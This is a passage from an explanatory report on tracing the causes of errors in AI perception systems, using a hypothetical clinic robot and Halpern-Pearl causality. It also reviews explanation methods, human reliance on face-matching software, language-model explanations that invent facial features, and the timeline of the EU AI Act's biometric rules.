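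This is a strong argument against treating a heat map as a full account of a network, but it is weaker against narrow claims, such as that a scarf caused a particular rejection. Running the same model on another photograph of the same person without the scarf would test that claim. Verification also answers a different question from the one a rejected traveller has. It can establish that a passport gate wrongly rejects one traveller in a hundred, but she wants to know whether to take off her glasses.

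## Tracing an interactive system's action to its causes

At a passport gate, a single model decides the outcome, so a traveller can take off her glasses and try again. Many other systems combine several models with ordinary program code, and people react to what the whole system does. An error can start in any part, and a saliency map for one model can't show whether that model's output affected the system's action.

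### A robot opens the wrong record

Suppose Ms Hart arrives at a clinic where a robot works at reception. She says "I'm Ms Hart, I'd like to check in", and a door slams as she gives her name. The robot greets her as Ms Park and displays Ms Park's record. A causal graph of the robot has an arrow wherever one part feeds into another:

```
camera → face matcher → action
microphone → speech recogniser → intent classifier → action
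stored dialogue state → action
```

The intent classifier assigns a command and picks out the name. The stored dialogue state holds the conversation so far and the day's appointments. If the face and the name point to the same person, the program opens that person's record. If they point to different people, it opens the record of whoever has the earlier appointment, and if only one of them gives a result, it uses that one. These are the values from the visit:

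| Part | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Face matcher (threshold 0.35) | Park, 0.41 (Hart, 0.38) | Hart |
| Speech recogniser | "I'm Ms Park, I'd like to check in" | "I'm Ms Hart, I'd like to check in" |
| Intent classifier | Check in, Park | Check in, Hart |
| Stored dialogue state | Park due at 10:00, Hart at 10:30 | The same |
| Action | Open Park's record | Open Hart's record |

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses equations to compute variables in such a graph from the variables with arrows into them. Factors outside the model set the variables that have no equation, such as who walks up to the desk. To intervene on a variable, an investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. For example, correcting the transcript to "Hart" changes what the intent classifier receives but not the recording.

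A robot's software already contains these equations, so an investigator can run them with one value changed. In medicine or economics, researchers have to estimate such equations from data.

Halpern's equations can't form a loop, but a conversation does, because the robot's action changes the stored dialogue state and affects what the visitor says next. An investigator can avoid the loop by drawing a separate copy of the graph for each turn, with arrows from each turn to the next.

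### Logging and replaying the visit

An accurate replay of the reception robot's action depends on a log of the raw image and audio, the scores of all candidates, the thresholds, the version of every model, the random seeds, and the dialogue state. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and reusing it normally reproduces those choices.

It is safer for each module to log the values it actually read than to match the modules' records afterwards by timestamp. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš et al., 2025) describes a system that lets an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, take part in conversations among several people. One module estimates every 0.8 seconds whom the speaker is addressing, while another updates its memory of where people are every 0.5 seconds. The researchers matched the modules'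 records by timestamp. Because the modules update at different rates, the value closest in time may not be the one the program used.

The investigator can then proceed as follows:

1. Replay the visit with nothing changed. If the robot doesn't open Park's record again, the log is missing something, and later replays can't be trusted.
2. Replace one part's output with the same output from the log. This should change nothing, a property that Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call consistency. If the action does change, the replay software is faulty.
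3. Replace one part's output with the correct one, let everything after it run again, and note the action.
4. Repeat this for combinations of parts.
5. Look inside the parts that made a difference, using the maps and internal tests for that kind of model.

Step 4 is manageable because there are so few parts. Even five parts, each either left alone or corrected, give only 32 combinations. Replays of Ms Hart's visit would give these results:

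| Corrected output | Face points to | Name points to | Record opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Park | Park | Park |
| Face match | Hart | Park | Park |
| Transcript | Park | Hart | Park |
| Face match and transcript | Hart | Hart | Hart |

The third row also clears the intent classifier, which picks out the right name once it has the right transcript.

Some parts of the system may be impossible to replay exactly. A speech recogniser that runs on another company's servers may have changed since the visit, or the company may not let customers set the random seed. The investigator can still insert the logged transcript to test everything downstream, but can't find out how the recogniser would have transcribed different audio.

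### Two errors that are each enough

Correcting only one error at a time would suggest that neither the false face match nor the misheard name mattered, because either was enough to make the robot open Park's record. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, under which an error counts as a cause only if the robot would not have opened the record without it. The test fails in the same way when either of two sounds is enough to identify a word. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

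The definition of causation that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl is meant to handle such cases. It applies to a particular event, such as this visit, and has three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- Under some setting of the other variables, changing the cause would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition by itself.

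The second condition needs a restriction, or almost anything could count as a cause. In the original 2001 version, the investigator may give other variables values they didn't have, but the outcome must still occur as long as the cause is in place, even if any of the variables left alone return to their actual values.

By this definition, the false face match is a cause, because the record would have depended on it if the recogniser had output "Hart". By the same reasoning, the misheard name is also a cause. Each makes a difference only after one other change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2 on the measure that Wu and colleagues applied to segments of audio.

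Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced this measure with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1. A part's responsibility therefore depends on what the other parts did, which makes the measure a poor guide to how urgently a part needs repair. If the robot also had a badge reader, and any one of three wrong results was enough to open Park's record, each would have a responsibility of 1/3, although the face matcher had performed as badly as before.

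### Which part acted first

The robot's program could also have worked in sequence, looking up the spoken name only if the face matcher found nobody. In that case, the program opened Park's record because of the false match and never used the name. Without the match, it would still have opened the record, because it would have looked up "Park".

This has the same structure as a standard example in the literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people call Suzy's throw the cause. It is also the cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, provided that the model distinguishes the two throws by including a variable for whose rock hit the bottle.

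For the robot, the corresponding variable is whether the name lookup ran. An investigator can hold it at its actual value, "did not run", and remove the false match. No record opens in that case, so the false match, not the misheard name, caused the robot to open the record. The log has to record which branch of the program ran, because the final action would be the same either way.

Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. The 1/2 assumes that a situation in which Billy throws and misses is too unreasonable to consider. Without that assumption, Suzy's responsibility would be 1, because their formula counts only variables that must change from their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so holding it to a miss counts as no change. They discuss restrictions like this one, but whoever builds the model has to choose whether to apply them.

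### The dispute over the definition

Halpern and Pearl have had to revise their definition because of counterexamples. In one, a man loads a gun that nobody fires, and a prisoner dies from another gun's bullet. The original version counts loading the first gun as a cause of the death. An updated version from 2005 corrects this but has other problems. Under that version, if one candidate beats another 17–2, the two people who voted for the loser aren't causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, those two voters become causes, because some of the winner's supporters could have voted for the third candidate.

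Halpern's modified version from 2015 avoids both results with a simpler rule, under which the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. The rule also changes the conclusion about Ms Hart's visit. The recogniser didn't output "Hart", so the investigator can't suppose that it did. The cause is now the two errors together, and each is only part of it.

Halpern considers this an advantage because the modified definition distinguishes a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started from one that needed both. Under the original definition, the lightning and the match are causes of both fires. An investigator would want to distinguish the two cases too, because fixing one fault prevents an error that needs both, but both faults must be fixed if either alone would cause the error.

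The verdict under the modified definition can still change with the choice of variables. Suppose the model has separate variables for whether Park's record opened because of the face only, the name only, or both. The investigator can hold "face only" and "name only" at their actual value, false. Correcting the face match then makes "both" false as well, so the record no longer opens and the face match becomes a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables must care how the outcome came about.

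He also admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) later proposed a more general definition. Roughly, A is a cause of B if some fact C is true and, with C held fixed, B would not have happened without A. Unlike the earlier definitions, it covers causes of the form "X or Y" and statements about what people believe.

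Many of a robot's variables are continuous, which also makes causes harder to trace. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) notes that almost all work on the causes of particular events deals with discrete variables, and proposes definitions of cause for systems that also change continuously. In Ms Hart's case, the investigator has to convert a similarity score of 0.41 into the event "match" before applying any of the definitions above.

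These disagreements don't affect the replay results. Under every definition, it is true that the error remains after either correction alone and disappears after both. Reporting this is more useful to an engineer than reporting "responsibility 1/2".

### When the error recurs only sometimes

Some recognisers choose tokens partly at random, so the same recording can produce different transcripts. To study the effect of the door slam, the investigator corrects the face match so that the outcome depends on the spoken name, then replays the visit with 100 new random seeds. The robot opens Park's record in 60 of the 100 replays, compared with 10 of 100 when the slam is removed from the recording.

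Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. With P₁ for the error rate with the slam and P₀ for the rate without it, where P₁ is the larger, the probability of necessity (PN) lies in the range

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁

Here the lower limit is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.83 and the upper limit is 1, because the two rates don't show how many of the 60 errors would have happened without the slam. It could be as many as ten, in which case the other 50 depended on the slam. It could also be none, if the ten errors without the slam all come from seeds that gave the right record with it.

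The formula assumes that nothing else differs systematically between the replays with and without the slam, a condition Tian and Pearl call exogeneity. It holds here because the investigator decides which replays include the slam and chooses the seeds at random. Getting a single value also requires monotonicity, which means that removing the slam never causes an error that wouldn't have happened with it. The probability is then exactly 0.83. But monotonicity is doubtful for audio, because a sudden silence can itself cause mishearings.

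The limits are also calculated as if the error rates were exact. With only 100 replays of each kind, the true lower limit could plausibly be between about 0.69 and 0.91. More replays would narrow that range but wouldn't close the gap between the lower limit and 1.

An investigator can close this gap by running each seed both with and without the slam and counting how many of the 60 errors disappear. If 52 do, the estimate is 52/60, or about 0.87. A doctor can't run this experiment, because the same patient can't be treated twice from the same starting point. The comparison works only if each part of the robot has its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise a shorter transcript could use fewer of them and change every later random choice. If the log contains the seed from the actual visit, a single replay without the slam can show whether the error on that visit disappears.

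Necessity also differs from sufficiency. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome in a case where neither was present. The slam was very probably necessary for the error, but based on the same error rates, the probability that adding a slam to a visit that went well would cause the error is only between 0.56 and 0.67.

Courts have used a similar calculation. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, the probability of necessity is above one half, so a given case among exposed people probably would not have occurred without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show that this reasoning is sound, and even cautious, if there is no confounding. Here the slam multiplies the error rate by six, which is well above the doubling threshold.

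Confounding is a serious problem when the rates come from ordinary visits instead of replays. Suppose the robot opens the wrong record in 60% of noisy visits and 10% of quiet ones. Noisy visits may also be crowded, with several faces in front of the camera. If 22% of the noisy visits would have gone wrong even without the noise, and noise never prevents an error, the probability of necessity is (0.60 − 0.22) / 0.60 = 0.63, instead of the 0.83 obtained by using the 10% rate from quiet visits. The 22% has to be measured in an experiment, such as replaying noisy visits with the noise removed.

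These limits use no knowledge of how the system works inside. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how knowing part of the causal graph can narrow them. This should suit robots, because their builders know most of the graph.

### What the visitor would have said

Ms Hart sees the wrong name on the screen and says, "That's not my appointment." The intent classifier labels this as a request to cancel, and the robot cancels Ms Park's appointment. The clinic wants to know whether the identification error caused the classification error.

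A replay can't show that the earlier errors led to the robot's later action, though it seems obvious that they did. If the investigator corrects the face match and the transcript, the robot displays Ms Hart's own record, but the next log entry is still her complaint about seeing the wrong one. She would presumably have said something else, but no recording of that exists.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes actual and alternative histories in terms of the information they share, which decreases the further they run from a common starting point. It also gives an example of how a general success rate can be badly wrong about a particular person because it ignores that person's actual history. In an invented group of students, 64% would pass an exam if made to attend a revision class, but among those who skipped the class and failed, only 24% would have passed if made to attend.

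The same problem limits attempts to fill the gap with a model of the user. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal graph for a robot that guides people through a virtual warehouse. In this graph, the robot's motion and how competent and understandable it seems affect how the person moves. The reception robot's graph also needs an arrow from the robot's action to the visitor's next sentence.

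Diehl and colleagues spent months collecting 2,964 eight-second samples from 60 people. These were still too few to learn the shape of the graph reliably, so they drew it themselves and estimated only the probabilities from the data. They also greatly simplified the problem by sorting changes in the distance between person and robot into a few typical patterns, whereas a visitor to a clinic can say anything. A model of this kind could estimate how visitors usually respond to a correct greeting, but it couldn't recover what Ms Hart would have said.

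The investigator can answer a narrower question by keeping Ms Hart's second sentence as it was and replaying only the second turn, which isolates the errors the robot made after she spoke. If correcting the intent label prevents the cancellation, the classifier's mistake was necessary for the cancellation, given what she said. Halpern and Pass use the same idea to separate two ways in which gender could affect a loan decision, through salary and through how reliable the applicant seems. They hold perceived reliability at its actual value, which leaves only the effect through salary.

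To study the whole chain, the clinic could greet some new visitors correctly and others by the wrong name, then count the cancellations in each group. That would show how often a wrong greeting leads to a cancellation. It would be evidence about Ms Hart only to the extent that she resembles those visitors.

### Causes outside the recording

An audio map may correctly mark the slam as the reason for the transcript, and a face map may mark the area around the eyes as the reason for the match, but these maps can mark only parts of the input. The action also depended on the people who trained the models, set the threshold and wrote the rule that opened a record without confirmation.

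In Halpern's framework, only variables that the equations compute can be causes, so anything the investigator treats as fixed background can't be one. Suppose, for example, that the model includes a variable for who has the earlier appointment. If the transcript had been right and the face match wrong, the program would have opened Park's record only because she was due first. The appointment order therefore also has a responsibility of 1/2 on the original definition, although it contained no error.

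The threshold is easy to add as a variable, since a replay can use any value for it. At 0.45, the face matcher would have reported no match, but the misheard name would still have opened Park's record. The threshold's responsibility is also 1/2.

A threshold can determine which parts of a system count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 80 kilograms are enough, the modified definition makes only the first company a cause. If 50 are enough, the two companies together are the cause. Similarly, if a robot adds up its evidence from faces and names, changing the threshold could shift the cause from one model to both, even if the scores stay the same.

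In Ms Hart's case, the program's design matters most. If the robot had asked "Are you Ms Park?" before opening the record, the two models' errors would not have been enough to display it before she answered. The missing question is a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1, while each model has a responsibility of 1/2. Investigating only the two models would miss the most effective repair, which is to add the question.

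Training data is the hardest of these causes to test. To find out whether the face matcher confused the two women because its training data included too few similar faces, developers would need more than a log of the visit. They would have to retrain the matcher with more such faces, and do so several times because two training runs can differ by chance.

A design choice can have a responsibility of 1 without anyone being at fault. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern suggest that for legal purposes, what someone should have known may matter more than what they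 did know. They deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so their measures can't decide moral questions alone.

### What robots have been built to explain

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) divides "why" questions about a robot's behaviour into "how come?" and "what for?". For example, a robot sent for a cold drink might go to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. Asked why, it could reply that the user's brother drank the cold one this morning ("how come?") or that the user will want a cold drink when going out later ("what for?"). A program that stores its goals can answer "what for?" by reporting them, but the answer to "how come?" may depend on how a neural network processed an image or a sound.

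Bečková and colleagues list seven ways in which the iCub system shows what is happening, such as which modules are active, and four in which it explains why. The system's network for identifying whom a speaker is addressing takes images of the speaker's face and measurements of body posture, and chooses between the robot, a person on the left and a person on the right. Weights inside this network provide three kinds of explanation. They indicate which parts of the face image the network used, whether face or posture counted more, and whether the beginning, middle or end of the utterance mattered most.

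The measured weights give little support to the last two. The weight for the face was almost always about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the system nearly always reports face and posture as equally important. They may not be, since a large weight can have little effect on the output, as with cross-attention. Networks that used longer lists also produced more even weights, so the explanation partly reflects a design choice.

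The weights for time are just as even: in sequences of ten video frames, they averaged 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.0055. Bečková and colleagues recommend that the robot mention part of an utterance only if its weight exceeds the average by more than 0.02, because the robot's comments then match what people expect. In sequences like these, the robot would hardly ever make such a comment. A better test than people's expectations would be to cover the face or freeze the posture and check whether the answer changes.

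The program's records can also provide an explanation. The robot records whether each person around it is to its left, to its right or in front. If the network predicts that the speaker was addressing someone on the left, but the robot detects nobody there, a rule changes the predicted addressee to the robot. The robot can then say that it has corrected itself and why.

In a trial with 122 utterances, this rule corrected 7 of the network's 24 wrong answers. Eight researchers acted out the conversations, and an experimenter located the speaker's voice for the system, so the figures may not carry over to a busy reception desk. Still, this explanation is true of the program almost by definition, because the rule ran and changed the answer, but it doesn't explain why the network originally chose the left.

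Most other work relies on such records too. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, by Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, reviews causal explanation in autonomous robots. Eight of the nine approaches in its main table use representations that people can write or read, such as task graphs, planning languages, and databases of objects and their relations. The ninth imitates an opaque controller with a decision tree that has a simple formula at the end of each branch, so its explanations are only as faithful as the imitation.

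Planning software is the best suited to explaining why a system did one thing instead of another. In one system covered by the review, when a user asks why the robot did A and not B, the software computes a new plan that must include B and lets the user compare the two plans. This is similar to replacing one part's output and running the rest again.

Surprises in perception are much less well covered. Marfil and colleagues describe a robot carrying a box that falls when the robot hits a pothole it hadn't detected. They suggest that the robot could list possible causes, run each in an internal simulator with potholes of different sizes and positions, and keep the one whose simulated sensor readings best match the real ones. They present this as an imagined scenario and report no test. The review may also miss recent work because its count of publications stops in January 2024.

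| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you think she was speaking to him? (iCub) | Weights inside a perception network |
| Why did you change your answer? (iCub) | A stored list of people's positions and a rule |
| Why did you do this instead of that? (planners) | A new plan that includes the alternative |
| Why did the task fail? (Bayesian networks) | Probabilities learned from simulated attempts |
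| Why did the controller act this way? (decision tree) | A simpler model that imitates the controller |
| Why did the box fall? (proposal only) | Simulated replays of possible causes |

Answering Ms Hart's question about why the robot took her for Ms Park would require information from two perception networks and the program's records. None of these systems traces an action back through both a face matcher and a speech recogniser. The iCub system transcribes speech with a version of Whisper, but its explanations don't cover the transcript, so they couldn't show that the door had caused an error in recognising her name.

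## Giving explanations to operators, users and people affected

The engineer who maintains the clinic's robot needs the replay results, because they show which corrections would have kept Ms Park's record closed. Ms Hart needs a much shorter explanation, and a saliency map would be of little use to her. She wants to know that the robot got both her face and her name wrong, that it cancelled a stranger's appointment as a result, and whom to call about it.

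### What each reader needs

To find and reproduce a fault, a developer needs the raw input, all the scores, the model versions, and the maps or internal tests for each model. An examiner deciding whether two photographs show the same person needs both photographs, the match score, the error rates at the threshold in use, and any reason to distrust the comparison, such as a turned head.

A user whose voice command failed usually needs to see only the transcript and the predicted intent. If they said "heat down" and the heater's display shows "feet down", they know to repeat the command. A person wrongly identified by face recognition needs to know what match the system returned, how often such matches are wrong, who acted on the match, and how to challenge the result.

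Phillips and Przybocki (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, sort readers of explanations by how quickly they must act and how much detail they want. A police officer at an active crime scene needs a brief reason for a match. A detective has more time and needs enough detail to support an arrest. A jury may want to hear, in lay terms, how the system performs in similar cases, and a convict preparing an appeal may want every detail.

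A person's need for an explanation can also change with the outcome. In another of their examples, a bank checks callers by voice. A customer who passes the check needs hardly any explanation, but one who fails it wants a reason at once. The bank needs a fuller record in case someone reports fraud months later. The system should therefore store an explanation with every decision, even if nobody reads most of them.

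### The four principles

Phillips and Przybocki work at NIST, and their four principles set out what a biometric system owes its users:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or a reason for every decision.
- Interpretability: the reader understands the explanation and can use it for the task at hand.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation describes how the system really reached its conclusion. (The paper's opening list repeats the wording of the second principle here, apparently by mistake, but its later discussion gives this meaning.)
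- Knowledge limits: the system flags cases that its developers did not design or test it for.

The first principle is easy to satisfy because a confidence score alone counts as a reason. The third principle, which is close to what this field calls faithfulness, is the hard one. It applies whether or not the decision was right. For example, if a system correctly matches two photographs of a man because of his glasses, a sensible-sounding explanation that cites the similarity of his jaw is still wrong.

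Knowledge limits may be the most useful principle in practice, because withholding a result can prevent an error that an explanation would only describe afterwards. A system built for frontal faces should return no result when given two profile views, and a voice system should return no decision when the caller is shouting, crying or barely speaking.

In 2021 NIST published a version of the principles for AI systems in general. NIST renamed the second principle "meaningful" and extended the fourth, so that a system should also operate only when its confidence in its output is high enough. Both versions are guidance with no legal force.

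### Whether explanations improve decisions

People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite error rates of 10 to 20% under ideal conditions, even among professionals. Software could help a lot if people knew when to trust it.

In the first experiment, 94 people from German universities judged 192 pairs of faces. They judged a quarter of the pairs without help and the rest with a "match" or "mismatch" verdict from FaceNet, which was right 93% of the time. They saw the verdicts labelled as coming from a system with 95% accuracy, 70% accuracy or unknown accuracy, although all of them came from FaceNet.

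The verdicts helped a little. For a typical participant and pair, the published statistical model implies about 92% correct answers without help and 94% with the verdicts labelled 95% accurate. The averages hide what happened when FaceNet was wrong:

| Accuracy shown on screen | Correct answers, right verdict | Correct answers, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
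| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

Pairs that fool a network may also be harder for people, which would explain part of the drop. It wouldn't explain the differences between the rows, because Kokje and colleagues rotated the labels so that each pair appeared with every label. Advertising a high accuracy evidently made people more likely to accept a mistake, though the figures are rough because there were only 14 wrong verdicts.

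Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, found that professionals, like novices, did worse when the advice was wrong.

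Showing a score as well as a verdict has not improved people's decisions so far, although a score near the threshold should make them suspicious. Ng found that scores shown beside wrong labels had no effect on decisions. According to Kokje and colleagues, two earlier studies also found that similarity ratings did not improve accuracy. In one of them, *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) conclude that the human operator is a limiting factor in the partnership with the system.

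The evidence on saliency maps is no more encouraging. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether 18 faces were real or computer-generated, then judged 18 more with a neural network's verdict, a heat map related to Grad-CAM, or both. The verdict alone made people more accurate, but the heat map did not. Participants also ignored a lot of good advice. Even those who knew their network was right 90% of the time were right only 65% of the time themselves.

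In another matching task, 54 people tried to identify hotels from photographs, and visual explanations again made no difference to their accuracy. Neither task is face matching, so a good map might still help an examiner. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that in other fields, explanations improved decisions in some studies, had no effect in others, and in some made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

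Many studies measure which explanations people like instead of how well people decide when using them. *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 61 people, and 78% preferred an explanation that scored named parts of the face to an ordinary LIME heat map. The paper reports that 12% preferred the heat map, but its figures for people with and without a technical background fit 43 votes against 12, which would be 22%. One person who preferred the heat map objected to translating a model's methods into human terms if the result was less accurate. The survey can't show whether that worry was justified, because participants didn't have to spot wrong matches.

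Testing whether people understand a model is more useful than asking which explanation they prefer, but it doesn't show whether they make more accurate decisions. Nahulanthran and Tian explained the output of a facial expression recogniser in terms of named muscle movements. Participants understood the model better when the explanation included text than with existing methods. In speech, 35 people rated how plausible Pastor and colleagues' word scores were, but didn't use them to correct anything. A more useful experiment would give editors the same transcripts with and without highlighted words, then count the errors they missed and the correct words they wrongly changed.

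The best results come from combining an examiner's independent rating with the system's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes earlier work in which researchers combined the similarity ratings of one trained examiner and an algorithm, and the combination made no errors on the test. It won't be error-free with every camera, but the procedure is worth copying. The examiner records her own rating before she sees the system's score or map, so the system can't sway her judgement, and software then combines the two ratings.

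### Turning a saliency map into answers

A heat map leaves its reader to work out what the colours mean. DeAndres-Tame, Faisal and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Words*, built a chatbot that answers questions about a face match instead:

1. An ArcFace network compares the two photographs. Software converts the similarity score into an estimated probability that they show the same person.
2. Four methods remove or add parts of the photographs and record how the score changes, giving four saliency maps. A fifth map averages them.
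3. The software lines the maps up with nine regions of the face, such as the chin and the left eyebrow, and grades each region from 1 (most important) to 5 (least).
4. A script writes the grades, the score, the decision and some definitions out as plain sentences.
5. BERT, a language model trained to answer questions about a passage, finds the answer in those sentences. If its confidence is low, it tries again with only the sentences most similar to the question.

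The answers therefore depend on the matcher's score. BERT doesn't process the photographs, and this version copies its answers from the passage. It can pick the wrong sentence, but it can't add a detail, such as a scar, that the passage doesn't mention.

DeAndres-Tame and colleagues asked the chatbot nine questions in 16 wordings each and checked all 144 answers by hand. The chatbot always answered correctly when asked how sure it was, and it named the most important feature correctly 87% of the time. When asked "What is the decision?", it was right in only 69% of cases. In the rest, it explained what a matching decision is, but a more precise follow-up question always corrected this. These figures measure how accurately the chatbot reports what is in its notes, not whether the notes describe the network correctly or whether users catch more false matches.

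The most can go wrong in the third step. In a published example, one of the two photographs shows a person in a face mask. Three maps give the left eyebrow a grade of 1, the best, and the other two give it a 5, the worst. It ranks first because its average of 2.6 is the best of any region. A user who hears that the left eyebrow mattered most wouldn't guess that two of the five maps gave it the worst grade. One of those two maps gave a 5 to all nine regions, so it can't be used to rank them.

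The probability of a true match needs careful explanation because it depends on how common genuine matches are. Suppose a score is four times as likely for two photographs of one person as for two strangers. If half of all comparisons involve the same person, the probability of a true match is 80%. If only one in a thousand does, as might happen in a search through a large gallery, the same score gives about 0.4%.

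Doh and colleagues' text also starts from the matcher's score. Their method removes one named region at a time from both photographs and records the change in similarity. It then multiplies each change by a weight for the region's importance across many other faces. With 30 regions, the weights run from 30 down to 1. A language model with 7 billion parameters receives a table of the results and writes a short explanation. Because of the weights, this explanation only partly describes the pair being compared, and a region whose removal lowers the pair's score by 0.01 can rank above one whose removal lowers it by 0.10.

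The language model can also add unsupported material. The table contained nothing about a grandmother, but one of the three models that Doh and colleagues tried illustrated its answer with two photographs of somebody's grandmother, taken a year apart. The answer included the claim that the matcher would rate her nose as dissimilar.

### When a second model supplies the reasons

Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can compare two faces in fluent prose without any map. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 had to explain AdaFace's decisions. GPT-4o wrote about eyelids, eyebrows and jawlines, and sometimes corrected AdaFace's mistakes. This makes it useful as a second opinion, but its text in those cases didn't explain AdaFace's reasons, because AdaFace had reached the opposite conclusion.

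Written explanations of face comparisons can also be wrong about the photographs. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, by Sony, Jain and Ross, tested explanations from multimodal large language models on difficult images with extreme poses. Even when the verdict was correct, the explanations often relied on features that a reader couldn't verify or that weren't there. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that giving the models a face recogniser's score and decision improved their verdicts but didn't stop them from inventing features.

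Special training is one possible remedy. *VerLM* (2026) presents a model that decides whether two faces match and gives either a short reason or a detailed list of differences. But Estrada-Real and colleagues point out that another language model, Llama 2, wrote the descriptions it learned from. The developers do not analyze invented details.

Estrada-Real and colleagues' own system, from August 2026, combines several vision-language models. Two of them compare the same two photographs, and each gives a similarity score and a written justification. A third model makes the final decision. The researchers varied what the third model received, using 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They used dedicated face recognition networks only for comparison, so none of the text explains those networks' scores.

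The table gives the equal error rate, and the share of genuine matches that each system missed at two stricter thresholds. All four combinations use the same three vision-language models, Gemma, Qwen and InternVL3. InternVL3 makes the final decision in the two rows without photographs, and Gemma makes it in the last two:

| System | Equal error rate | Missed, 1 false match per 1,000 | Missed, 1 false match per 10,000 |
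|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 5.62% | 6.05% | 6.13% |
| Gemma, the best single model | 1.30% | 6.88% | 21.38% |
| Third model sees scores | 1.17% | 5.17% | 22.02% |
| Scores and justifications | 1.24% | 5.23% | 21.86% |
| Scores and photographs | 1.08% | 6.49% | 27.59% |
| Scores, photographs and justifications | 1.06% | 7.20% | 30.52% |

The justifications barely changed the equal error rate. At the strictest threshold, the system with the most information missed nearly a third of genuine matches, five times as many as AdaFace did.

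AdaFace's high equal error rate is also odd. Its miss rate barely changes with the threshold, which suggests most misses have another cause, perhaps cropping software that picked the wrong person in a group photograph. The vision-language models received the uncropped photographs. They may also have seen these well-known images in training, as Estrada-Real and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the vision-language models are better at recognising faces.

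The researchers inspected a few hard cases themselves to assess the explanations. In one, Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The researchers judged this explanation specific and well grounded in the photographs, which is worrying because an operator would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The explanations were more helpful with group photographs, where they sometimes showed that a model had compared the wrong people.

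Another approach is to describe the embedding instead of the photographs. *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* uses CLIP's text encoder to find descriptions of attributes that an embedding contains. These descriptions are based on information the matcher encodes, but an attribute in the embedding may not have affected the match.

| Source of the text | What it draws on | Whose reasons it gives |
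|---|---|---|
| DeAndres-Tame and colleagues | Graded maps of the matcher's score | The matcher's, if the maps are right |
| Doh and colleagues | Score changes, reweighted by other faces | The matcher's, in part |
| *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* | The matcher's embedding | None: it lists what the embedding contains |
| *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* | The photographs | A second model's opinion |
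| Estrada-Real and colleagues | The photographs, plus other models' scores and texts | The deciding model's own account, which may not match its computation |

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many biometric ones. According to Estrada-Real and colleagues, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for operators to interpret their output, and to come with information about accuracy, limitations and risks. Article 14 requires effective human oversight and explicitly mentions the danger of relying too much on a system. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

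These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

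Annex III also excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A shop's system for finding known shoplifters would probably fall under the rules, while one that unlocks a phone for its owner would not.

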